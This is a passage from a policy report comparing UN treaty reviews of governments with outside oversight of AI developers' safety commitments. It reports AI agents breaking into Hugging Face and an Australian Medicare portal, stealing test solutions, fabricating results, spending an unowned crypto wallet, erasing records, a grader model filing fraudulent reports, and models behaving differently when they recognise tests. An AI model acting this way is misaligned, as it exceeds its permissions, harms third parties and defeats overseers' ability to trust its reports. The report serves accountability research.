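The study tests for a cumulative effect, so it compares countries with longer and shorter histories of review rather than countries before and after one hearing. There is good reason to expect the benefit to build up, because a committee's recommendations become more detailed with each review, and a government that ignored one has to explain itself again to people who remember it.

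The main difficulty in measuring the effect of review is that governments partly choose whether to report. The study covers 621 reports from 1982 to 2014, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a university summary. Richer and larger countries were more likely to report in any given year, and countries that had joined more human rights treaties were slightly more likely to do so. If women's rights also improve faster in rich countries, anyone who simply compared countries that report with those that don't would credit the Committee for the effects of economic growth.

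### The effect on torture

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) studied the same problem for the Convention against Torture, which has a similar reporting cycle. They followed 154 states from 1988 to 2014, 53 of which had completed at least three full reviews.

They measured conduct with a score that combines several kinds of abuse, including torture, killings by the state, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Zero is the average across all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation. The score also corrects for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time, which would otherwise make recent governments look worse than earlier ones.

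Creamer and Simmons first estimated each country's chance of being reviewed in each year, based on its wealth, population, institutions, treaty memberships, past conduct and previous reviews. They then compared the scores of reviewed and unreviewed countries two years later, giving more weight to countries whose review history was unlikely given those estimates.

Suppose two countries are reviewed in the same year, and the model had put their chances of review at 80 per cent and 20 per cent. A simplified version of the method weights each country by 1 divided by its probability of review, which gives the first a weight of 1.25 and the second a weight of 5. The second country counts four times as much, so countries that were likely to be reviewed anyway no longer dominate the result.

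The table sets the estimates beside two changes that Creamer and Simmons use for scale.

| Change | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| Undergoing a single review | 0.150, barely distinguishable from zero |
| Undergoing one additional review | 0.235 |
| Argentina, 2004 to 2005, as a new president purged the military and police leadership | 0.267 |
| Ukraine, 2004 to 2005, after the Orange Revolution | 0.185 |

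Creamer and Simmons call the effect modest, but the comparison with Ukraine makes it look surprisingly large. A review involves two or three meetings of three hours each. One more review seems unlikely to do as much for prisoners as the first year after a revolution, even counting the work it prompts at home.

### Whether willing governments explain the result

The obvious alternative explanation is that the governments that take part in reviews are the ones that already want to improve. Creamer and Simmons adjusted for everything they could measure that might reflect this political will, but nobody can measure it directly.

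They therefore calculated how much hidden goodwill it would take to undermine their finding. If the reviewed countries would have scored higher anyway by 0.1, for reasons missing from the model, the effect of an additional review stops being statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. At the looser 10 per cent level it survives a hidden advantage of about 0.16. (They describe 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect, but it is 43 per cent of 0.235.)

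The study concludes that hidden factors are unlikely to change the result much, because the unmeasured difference would have to be large. But Ukraine's score moved by almost 0.2 in a single year, so a difference of that size between willing and unwilling governments seems plausible.

Two facts support the study's conclusion. Governments with good records were no more likely to report than those with bad ones. Countries that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, but had fallen behind them by 2014. The second comparison is rough, because a country that joined the treaty late had no time to complete three reviews.

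On balance, the evidence makes a small positive effect more likely than none, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

The data also end in 2014, before the UN began cancelling sessions. If reviews work by repetition, the backlog reduces their effect as well as delaying it. Assuming the torture estimate held and the effects added up, three reviews in twelve years would raise a country's score by about 0.7, while one review, which is closer to CEDAW's current pace, would raise it by 0.235.

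### The sceptics

Before these studies, the common view was that the reports achieved very little. Creamer and Simmons cite Hathaway's 2002 article *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* and a 2013 book by Hafner-Burton as arguing that weak enforcement has kept treaties from doing much for people's rights. Hafner-Burton wrote that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter".

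Hathaway asked what joining a treaty achieves, whereas Creamer and Simmons compared states that had already joined one. Repeated questioning could help even if joining alone achieved nothing. Creamer and Simmons object that the consensus Hafner-Burton cites was informal and untested. That is fair, although their own tests leave room for doubt.

Krommendijk's objection is harder to answer because it concerns how officials behave. Krommendijk interviewed people in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland for a 2014 study subtitled "Paper-pushing or policy prompting?", and concluded that officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the review process. The Dutch record on pregnancy discrimination fits this conclusion well, because the government answered requests for enforcement with awareness campaigns.

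Both findings could be right. These three countries are wealthy democracies with plenty of their own experts, so they may gain less from review than the average country in a worldwide study. Officials may also underestimate the process if it works mainly by giving campaigners something to use against them.

### What happened to 2,559 recommendations

Another way to test the process is to follow individual recommendations. *International Human Rights Recommendations at Home*, by Haglund, Hillebrecht and Read, tracks recommendations and rulings from 2007 to 2016 on violence against women and women's economic rights in 47 European states. Its sources are the CEDAW Committee, the European Court of Human Rights and the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review one another.

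States complied fully with 1,005 of the 2,559, or 39 per cent. In 788 cases, or 31 per cent, they made no progress or refused outright. Most of the rest fell in between, for example because a ministry had received instructions but not finished the work, or because the government did not mention the subject in its next report.

In 2009 the CEDAW Committee told Denmark, which has a good overall record, to reduce its gender pay gap by using job evaluations that take account of gender. Denmark declined on the grounds that "discrimination is a minor problem". People in the Danish government and civil society told Haglund and colleagues that recommendations often fail because officials have to decide which ones matter most, get several agencies to cooperate, and judge what is politically possible.

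A compliance rate of 39 per cent is higher than the sceptics' account suggests, but it probably overstates the reviewers' influence, because some governments would have passed the same law without being asked. The rate also relies largely on states' own reports, so a government could have improved its score by exaggerating its progress.

### Persuading and teaching officials

Creamer and Simmons propose four ways that reviews could improve conduct: officials absorb the committee's standards, they learn practical methods, people at home put pressure on them, and courts or other bodies develop the law. Their evidence suggests that each is plausible but doesn't prove that any of them caused the improvements.

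Researchers read records of hearings with five Latin American countries under four treaties. During the Cold War, committee members were deferential and often hinted at a problem by asking for clarification. By the late 1990s some had become openly confrontational, and by the early 2010s most discussions were technical. Research on persuasion suggests that respectful criticism from experts, repeated in person, is most likely to change someone's mind.

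Some delegations accepted criticism. Mexico's agreed with a CEDAW Committee member that a discriminatory culture within government was holding women back in politics, and promised programmes to promote them. But in comments on the whole treaty system, some governments complained of a "one-way dialogue" that felt like appearing in court.

Officials can learn to sound cooperative, which weakens this evidence. The same doubt applies to the growing candour of state reports, which Creamer and Simmons also cite.

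It is easier to see how officials could learn practical measures from a review. When the Committee reviewed Chile, committee member Marion Bethel suggested prosecuting human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. Delegations often include people from the ministries that would have to act on such advice. Creamer and Simmons also surveyed 26 current and former committee members, 70 per cent of whom agreed that reporting had helped them learn about common failings and good practices. But officials most need to learn, and Krommendijk found them unwilling.

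SaferAI found that AI developers could borrow a lot from one another's safety frameworks, so a reviewer who had read them all could give every company useful advice. A company might take that advice more readily than a government would, because copying a rival's risk tolerance takes little work and involves no loss of sovereignty. Knowledge that takes a lot of work to develop, such as how to make a safeguard resist attack, is harder to pass on if a company regards it as a trade secret.

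Persuasion is less promising, because it depends on repeated meetings with the same experts and developers have no standing reviewer.

### Newspapers and campaigners

Domestic pressure probably matters most. Creamer and Simmons searched the three largest newspapers in each of 15 Latin American countries for articles on the torture convention. Coverage rose sharply in the year of a review and remained somewhat higher the year after. Mexico and Venezuela each had more than 30 articles in their review year. Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia had far less coverage, largely because they had fewer reviews.

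In Venezuela, press coverage depended heavily on the hearing. Newspapers barely covered the process until the committee reviewed the country in 2014, when they followed the claims and counterclaims closely. Some Mexican articles pointed out where the government's report and the shadow reports disagreed.

Press coverage is still sparse, even in Mexico, one of the countries with the heaviest coverage. *Reforma* published 31 articles mentioning the convention from 1995 onwards, a couple a year at most, and 11 of them were about the review or its recommendations. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights* reports a similar search for CEDAW, which found that coverage varied between countries but that reviews did generate public discussion.

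NGOs responded more consistently. Between 2007 and 2014, they sent the CEDAW Committee 1,026 shadow reports for 182 state reports, or between five and six for each. About a third came from domestic groups. According to REDCEDAW, the activist Beatriz Quintero says the reports that NGOs submit between reviews have made Colombia's government comply faster and helped achieve progress on abortion and legislation. Quintero helped produce such reports, so her account is informed but not neutral.

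Governments with worse torture records attracted more shadow reports, up to a point. Local groups wrote far less about governments that tortured systematically, presumably because doing so was dangerous. Creamer and Simmons accept that reviews do little in stable autocracies, and they chose Latin America partly because its press and campaigners were free enough for publicity to work. Their newspaper evidence therefore shows what reviews can do under fairly good conditions.

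### From a recommendation to a law

Parliaments are where pressure can turn into an obligation. Creamer and Simmons traced three recommendations by the Committee against Torture through legislative debates.

| Country | Recommendation | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2004: create a body to inspect prisons and investigate alleged torture | Parliament approved it in November 2012 | 8 years |
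| Chile | 2009: adopt a definition of torture that matches the treaty | A law in November 2016, without a proposed ban on amnesties, pardons and time limits | 7½ years |
| Mexico | 2012: fix weak laws on preventing, investigating and punishing torture | A new law in June 2017 | 4½ years |

Legislators cited the committee in all three countries. In Argentina, a senator urged colleagues to hurry because the committee's representatives would be coming back. The senator's appeal is the clearest illustration of why repeated review might matter, although the immediate trigger was a subcommittee visit rather than a report.

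The recommendations mostly helped people who already wanted the change. Left-wing deputies in Chile and opposition parties in Mexico could argue that independent experts agreed with them. Creamer and Simmons avoid claiming that the committee caused the laws.

The CEDAW Committee now appeals to legislators directly. In its concluding observations on Mexico, it invited Congress to carry out the Committee's recommendations before the next report. Mexican legislators had already referred to CEDAW more often than legislators elsewhere in the region, yet discrimination and violence against women persisted during the country's first twenty years as a party to the treaty.

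Progress can also reverse, since a committee can help reformers while they are in power but cannot keep them in office. Argentina passed several reforms after its 2002 review and 2004 follow-up, and legislators often cited CEDAW when passing them. GQUAL Campaign's *Civil society warns of setbacks in gender parity during CEDAW’s evaluation* (2026) reports that NGOs warned of a systemic setback in equality policies at Argentina's February 2026 review.

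Courts can enforce the Committee's recommendations when a government is unwilling to act on them. In July 2018, according to LSE's *40 Years of CEDAW*, Spain's Supreme Court held that the recommendations in *González Carreño v. Spain* were binding on the country's courts. But that case was an individual complaint under the Optional Protocol, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat the concluding observations that end a periodic review.

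### When companies report on themselves

Self-reporting has a better reputation in domestic regulation than in human rights. Creamer and Simmons cite research suggesting that it has helped reduce pollution by making monitoring cheaper and encouraging companies to correct violations. They also say that reporting contributes to a norm of self-policing, citing a 2011 study by Toffel and Short on whether companies that voluntarily self-report also police themselves effectively.

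These systems usually rely on penalties, which makes them an awkward precedent for voluntary AI commitments. A company has a reason to confess if it would otherwise face a worse outcome. The US energy regulator, for instance, often closes cases without sanctions when a company reports its own violation. But leniency gives a company no reason to confess unless it has a realistic chance of getting caught.

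California's law gives developers only a weak incentive to admit violations. If outsiders would discover one violation in ten, the maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of at most $100,000. Admitting the violation could easily cost a developer more than that in lost customers.

The American rule on conflict minerals is a closer match because it relied mainly on embarrassing companies. It led some companies to trace their supplies after poor early reports. Companies with dispersed supply chains were less likely to certify their minerals as conflict-free. Some campaigners for the rule credit it with a decline in mining by armed groups in the Congo, but they may not be impartial.

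A compulsory question can likewise make an AI company collect information it would not otherwise have had. If every developer had to publish how often its staff had overridden a safeguard, a company that had never counted would have to start counting or say that it did not know.

### Who can put pressure on a developer

Women can vote, sue and organise against a government that mistreats them, but the people who would suffer most from an AI developer's worst mistakes usually have no comparable way to put pressure on the company.

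Customers are a weak substitute for voters. Someone who buys a coding assistant gets all the benefit of a better model but bears only a tiny share of the risk that it helps a stranger make a weapon. Customers will complain if a model leaks their data, so criticism is more likely to improve safeguards that protect customers than those that protect everyone else.

Investors care about lawsuits and bans, but they also care about lost sales, and a pause costs money immediately. Investors may help most because companies have to be careful about what they tell them. For example, Anthropic's November announcement about its research threshold appeared in a stock market filing.

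Staff are probably the closest thing a developer has to a domestic constituency. They understand the technical claims, can often see whether a safety document is accurate, and can leave for a competitor much more easily than citizens can leave their country. An outside review could help a worried employee as the Committee against Torture helped Chilean deputies, by giving them independent experts to cite in an argument with management. This depends on employees being free to speak, so their contracts and the company's whistleblowing policy matter as much as the review.

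Regulators and legislators have the most power, and they have moved faster on AI than the Latin American parliaments did on torture. California required safety frameworks less than two and a half years after Anthropic published its first one. A reviewer who wants to change a reluctant company's conduct should write for legislators as well as the company.

The large developers already get far more press attention than the torture convention gets in most countries. But they don't face a review hearing, which would give journalists a date, a list of questions and a company representative who has to answer.

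### Developers under criticism

The record so far is mixed, and in each case something other than criticism may explain what the company did.

- **Anthropic and METR.** Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR's review. The timing suggests that the review mattered, but Anthropic gave expected future models as its reason.
- **Anthropic's pause commitment.** The company did not restore the commitment after critics objected, although it later paused some releases voluntarily.
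- **Google's missing model card.** Google published the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner than it had said it would.
- **OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex.** OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint by defending its decision to release the model.
- **The AI Safety Index.** Some companies began to answer its questionnaire, but four leading developers still weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

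The last example is the most discouraging, because the index comes closest to repeated review. Competition between the companies may have outweighed any effect the index had, and their pledges might have weakened further without it. The index is also only a few years old, and the torture study found little effect from a single round of review.

Repeating the torture study on developers would not settle whether review changes their conduct. That study covered 154 states over 27 years, whereas twelve companies over three years provide only 36 observations, and there is no agreed score for how safely a company behaves. A new reviewing body could make the question easier to answer by reviewing six randomly chosen companies in its first year and the other six in its second. It would need to decide beforehand what to count, such as missed deadlines, safeguards in place at release and promises withdrawn.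 With only twelve companies, this comparison might detect a large effect but not a modest one.

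## What cannot be checked without access to models

Outsiders can usually detect a government's breach of CEDAW more easily than a developer's breach of a safety commitment, because discrimination happens to people who can describe it. Many of the developers' most important commitments concern what a model could do with its safeguards off, or what a company does before releasing a model, and the company itself holds most of the evidence on both.

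### How outsiders contradict a government

If a labour ministry reports that employers rarely dismiss pregnant women, a woman who was dismissed while pregnant can tell an NGO, a newspaper or a court without the ministry's permission. Her case proves little about how common such dismissals are, but a survey can estimate that. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made such an estimate by questioning mothers, so it did not have to rely on employers' or ministries' records.

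Governments also leave records in many places. A hospital has files on a patient who died, courts publish judgments, and prosecutors count convictions. These bodies may all belong to the state, but the ministry that writes the CEDAW report rarely controls them all, and their records were not made with the UN in mind. In its Poland inquiry, the Committee used interviews with women and doctors, along with figures from the prosecutor's office, and found that the law worked very differently from the government's description.

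Some abuses, such as torture by police, are much harder to see because they happen behind closed doors and the victims may be dead or too frightened to speak. Creamer and Simmons found that local groups wrote far less about governments that tortured systematically. The contrast with AI is therefore one of degree. But a tortured prisoner knows what happened, and his family may know that he has disappeared. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, nobody outside the company is worse off that day, so outsiders have nothing to report.

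### Who could contradict a developer

Customers are well placed to report a product's everyday failings, such as bad medical advice, but they cannot see how many employees could copy the model or whether the company tested it for help with bioweapons.

An organisation that a model attacks is closer to the woman who lost her job, but it may not know what attacked it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the Australian agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, apparently did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its data portals until OpenAI told it.

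That leaves the staff, who have the most to say and also the most to lose by saying it.

### Which promises need which evidence

Outsiders can check only some of the promises in the Seoul commitments. Besides its eight clauses, the text the UK government published lists best practices that signatories agreed to follow, such as protecting the weights of unreleased models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. The table sorts typical commitments, most of them from Seoul, by the evidence needed to check them.

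| Evidence needed | Typical commitments |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Publish a safety framework; set thresholds and explain the choice; report what models can and cannot do; give reasons for changing the approach |
| The public product | Let users tell whether sound or images are AI-generated; keep a released model from helping with an attack |
| Deeper access | Test models for dangerous capabilities without their safeguards; protect unreleased weights; control risks from using new models inside the company; decide correctly whether a model has crossed a threshold |

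Documents show whether and when a company published something, but they are little help in judging whether it is true. Asking the company directly may not help much either. MIT Technology Review put questions to the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, and six replied. The magazine found evidence of testing and of watermarks on AI-generated content, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues later scored companies on the commitments using public information and largely agreed with these findings, but both exercises relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

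A tester who gets the public product to help plan an attack has proved that its safeguards can fail. But a hundred failed attempts would not prove that the safeguards are reliable, because another attempt might succeed.

The four commitments in the last row are difficult for different reasons:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** The safeguards on a public model hide the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure.
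- **Security of weights.** A well-protected server and a badly protected one look much the same from outside, and a stolen model is still there after the theft. An outsider who tried to break in to find out would be committing a crime.
- **Internal use.** Employees may work with a model for months before customers see it, and some models never reach customers at all.
- **The threshold decision.** Someone has to weigh uncertain test results and decide what they mean. An outsider needs to know what that person had seen.

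Access to models can reveal risks from AI companies' internal use of AI that testing their public chatbots would not. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit examine their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes fabricating results or hiding what they had done. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

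### Levels of model access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that outsiders can have to a model before its release, plus no access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessments, adds access to material outside the model, making five levels in total.

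| Level | What the outsider can do | Technical term |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the released model with its safeguards on, like any customer | No access before release |
| Version without safeguards | Question the model before release, turn off its filters, use a version that never learned to refuse, and perhaps read its written reasoning | Black-box |
| Some of the internals | See how likely the model is to choose each word, observe some of its internal activity, and train it further on chosen data | Grey-box |
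| All of the internals | See and change everything that happens inside the model, and choose how further training works | White-box |
| Company records | Read logs, source code, training data, internal test results and documents about how the company runs itself | Outside-the-box |

The technical terms are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Black-box access can also mean questioning an unreleased model with all its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version that never learned to refuse as black-box, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as outside-the-box. When a system card mentions "external testing", knowing what the testers could do is therefore more useful than knowing which label applies.

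Outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether to grant even that. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals, source code, training data and internal test results as "highly limited".

Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about access. A tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works for several developers could accidentally pass secrets between them. A leaked list of weaknesses in a model's filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers or a supervised room for reading sensitive documents. This is convincing for a small number of vetted testers, but it would be a poor argument for giving everyone the same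 access.

### One Seoul promise at each level

In clauses II and IV of the Seoul commitments, a company promises to assess whether a model has crossed the company's thresholds, and to go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk to be below them. For example, a company might set a threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon and announce that its new model is below it.

A reader with only the documents can confirm that the threshold existed before the announcement. If the system card names a test and gives a score, she can also see whether the score is below the company's limit. Both checks only compare the company's statements with one another.

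A customer can ask the released model questions about dangerous subjects, but it will probably refuse to answer. It may have been trained to refuse questions it could answer, or it may be unable to answer them. A capability threshold concerns what the model is able to do, so a refusal is almost no evidence of whether the model has crossed it. Limits on the number of questions may also leave the customer with too few answers for reliable statistics.

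When the safeguards are off, a bad answer is some evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. The tester can give the model a set of difficult laboratory problems and compare its score with that of human experts. If she can read the model's written reasoning, she may see whether it attempted a problem and failed or deliberately made no attempt. She still can't rule out that a better-worded question would have produced a better answer.

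Access to internals helps with this last problem, because the tester can train the model a little further on relevant material and test it again. If its score rises sharply, a little training was enough to bring out the ability. That matters for the company's claim, since anyone who stole the weights could do the same training.

All this evidence is about the model, but the company promised something about its own conduct. It might never have run the test and been lucky, or it might have tested carefully and made an honest mistake. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs the company's records of which version it tested, when, how many times, and whether anyone objected to the conclusion. She should also look for results the company left out. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could select its best runs, or report only tests with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less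 dangerous than it would be if users got around them.

METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It could do so because it had read a private version of the company's risk report, and technical skill alone would not have been enough.

The Seoul text requires that it be "possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. A company whose own staff can make it could argue that it has met the requirement.

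### What outside testers miss

A tester with black-box access learns about a model by sending it prompts and reading its outputs. Charnock and colleagues point out that no tester can try every possible prompt, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

Rare behaviour is a particular problem. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that a tester sees it at least once in 1,000 attempts is

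$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or less than 10 per cent. After release, a million customers asking the same question once each would get the answer about 100 times.

With grey-box access, the tester can calculate the probability of an answer without waiting for it to appear. She multiplies together the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, given the words before it. The result covers only one wording, so she would need to add up the probabilities of many sentences with the same meaning to get the full risk.

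What outside testers can find also depends on how long they have. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. During a longer test, however, the company may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one tested.

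Testers with little information may also have to take the company's word for how their findings compare with its own. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is better than silence because, if false, it would be a clear lie rather than an omission. But it is still self-reporting, and METR could not use it to find a mistake that OpenAI had missed.

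Limited access can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. A tester who cannot repeat an alarming result may not find out that it was a fluke. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to give testers more time, at least when they are confident in their model.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a long test with the safeguards off relies on the model behaving roughly as it would in use, and that has become doubtful. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in its tests, but was concerned that this might be partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues trace this concern to Anthropic's own system card for the model.

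If a model can recognise tests, they could greatly understate how often it deceives its users. For example, a model might deceive its users in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will find deception in only 2 per cent of all tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make this figure look more precise without correcting it.

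Anthropic weakened one of its own good results by publishing this doubt. But readers cannot resolve the doubt without access to the model, so they cannot interpret the result.

Deeper access may help. Full transcripts would let a reviewer look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Researchers with white-box access can search for internal activity associated with ideas such as "lying" or "honesty", and could then check whether it matches what the model says. These methods are still developing, so access is necessary but not sufficient.

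A model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Human rights monitors face a similar problem when officials clean up a prison before a visit, but they can return unannounced or talk to former prisoners. The nearest equivalent for a model is to study records of its ordinary use, where nothing suggested a test, and those records belong to the company.

Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test instead of solving the tasks. If they had succeeded unnoticed, the company might have reported a high score that came from stolen solutions. Having another model grade the test may not help. In a case from 6 October, an OpenAI model used by the company as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

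### The Medicare breach

The 2026 incidents show roughly how much outsiders can find out when something goes wrong. The Medicare breach is the best documented, because an Australian senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time, except for that of the announcement, which Australia's prime minister made in New York.

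| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering "billions" of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public |
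| 11 September | Staff at the agency responsible, Services Australia, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 23 September | The prime minister announces the breach |
| 23 November | The minister releases the correspondence |

For the first 54 days, nobody seems to have known, including OpenAI. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but did not tell Services Australia. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or personal information. Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI had a record of what the agent had been trying to do.

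The public can now follow the government's part in this almost hour by hour, including the day and a half that the email sat unread. The timeline of OpenAI's part has little more than the breach, the date by which the company had recorded it and the date of the email, and it does not explain the 29 days. A parliament could make a minister release embarrassing emails, but nobody has made OpenAI do the same.

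### What OpenAI's other disclosures contained

OpenAI published six reports of AI misbehaviour on 16 September and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, all six cases arose during training or evaluation. Some involved a model trying to conceal its mistakes or fabricating data, which could happen without leaving any trace outside the company.

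By mid-October the total was 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that most of the incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent some of the money to finish a task.

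The most revealing evidence in both cases was the model's written reasoning. The first model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were "ethical" and carried on. The second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". The wallet's owner could have seen a payment go out, but only someone with OpenAI's logs could know that the model had considered whether it had permission. Checking a safety commitment about models pursuing their own aims depends on this kind of evidence.

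Estimates of the size of the Hugging Face attack also differed between investigators. In its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR then independently reviewed the attack with OpenAI's cooperation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the platform over six days, where earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

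METR says that to explain an incident like this, outside investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Most of these items would count as company records in the table of access levels, and no outsider could get them from the public product. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

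### What outsiders found by themselves

Some outsiders made important discoveries without OpenAI's help. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) worked with the nonprofit research lab Transluce to search the public records of a web security service that agents had used to get round limits on their internet access. They found agent activity going back to 6 March, about two months before the earliest incidents then known, and weaker signs from November 2025. They also found three attempts to break into public data providers, including an Australian government health website.

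Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that, according to Cable and colleagues' findings, the problem was more extensive than OpenAI had acknowledged, and that the company itself might not know its full extent. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported two more failed break-in attempts, based partly on the records of a Portuguese web archive. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, took only days to trace agents across 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic.

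This is the best example of outsiders finding out what a developer's models do. The researchers used evidence the company did not control to contradict its account of its own conduct, much as an NGO uses a survey to contradict a government's report.

The investigators also needed some luck, because the agents happened to use services that publish their records. Smalley reports evidence that the agents used tactics to erase records. Attribution was also difficult. Cable and colleagues could link two of the first three break-in attempts to OpenAI because the targets, methods and timing matched those of an earlier group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own.

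The limits of public records are clearest in the Australian case. The records showed an agent's failed attempt to get into one government health site. None of the attempted break-ins that Cable and colleagues found seems to have succeeded, and none targeted the Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered the successful breach through its own review.

### Reruns and open weights

Outsiders can repeat an experiment on a released model. A tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one word and see what difference that makes, then publish the question so that the company and its critics can repeat the test. An NGO cannot do this with a state. If it thinks unclear medical guidance caused a woman's death in Poland, it cannot test whether better guidance would have saved her. For claims about a public product, such tests provide better evidence than the CEDAW Committee usually gets.

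Developers often replace or update their models, and they can answer an embarrassing result by pointing out that it concerns an old version. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that testers keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because their developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy, remove its safeguards, train it further and study its internals without asking the developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models this way, and both got poor grades in the AI Safety Index, which depends heavily on what companies disclose. Outsiders can therefore check the models of some of the least communicative companies more thoroughly than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

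Publishing a model's weights does not give researchers access to the developer's records. They can find out that the model has a dangerous ability, but not whether the developer knew about it before release. They may also find out too late, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer that wanted to prove its good faith would do better to give a few testers access to the weights before release than to publish them afterwards.

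Neither reruns nor open weights would have helped with the incidents at OpenAI, many of which involved internal models the public could not use.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows that her company skipped a test can contradict its system card without white-box access, and she can describe the meeting where someone made the decision to skip it. She may be a better witness than any outside tester when a promise concerns the company's conduct.

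Companies can penalise employees for speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices that a model's weights are badly protected may not be covered.

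A whistleblower's evidence also has weaknesses. She may have seen only one team's results, or she may have a grievance. If she describes a meeting that only six people attended, her employer will probably guess who talked.

Employees also cannot report incidents that nobody in the company has noticed. Forlini reports that OpenAI disclosed four June incidents in October, and that it did not learn of three of them until August or September. Until then, even a brave and well-protected employee could not have reported those three, although the logs were available to anyone with permission to read them.

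An insider could help a reviewer most by identifying a document, because a company can easily deny a vague warning that it neglects safety. If she names a particular test report and its date, the reviewer can ask for it, and the company has to produce it, deny that it exists or refuse in public.

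## Inspections and audits as additions to reporting

Even when a reviewer knows which test report to ask for, someone must have the right to read it. Many governments have given UN experts a similar right of access to prisons, on condition that the experts keep most of their findings confidential. AI developers have also started to give outsiders access, but mostly on terms that each company sets.

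### How the torture treaty gained inspectors

The 1984 Convention against Torture relied mainly on state reports. Its committee could also investigate systematic torture, but it could visit a country only if the government agreed. In 2002 the UN General Assembly adopted an Optional Protocol that created a second body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, whose members visit places of detention.

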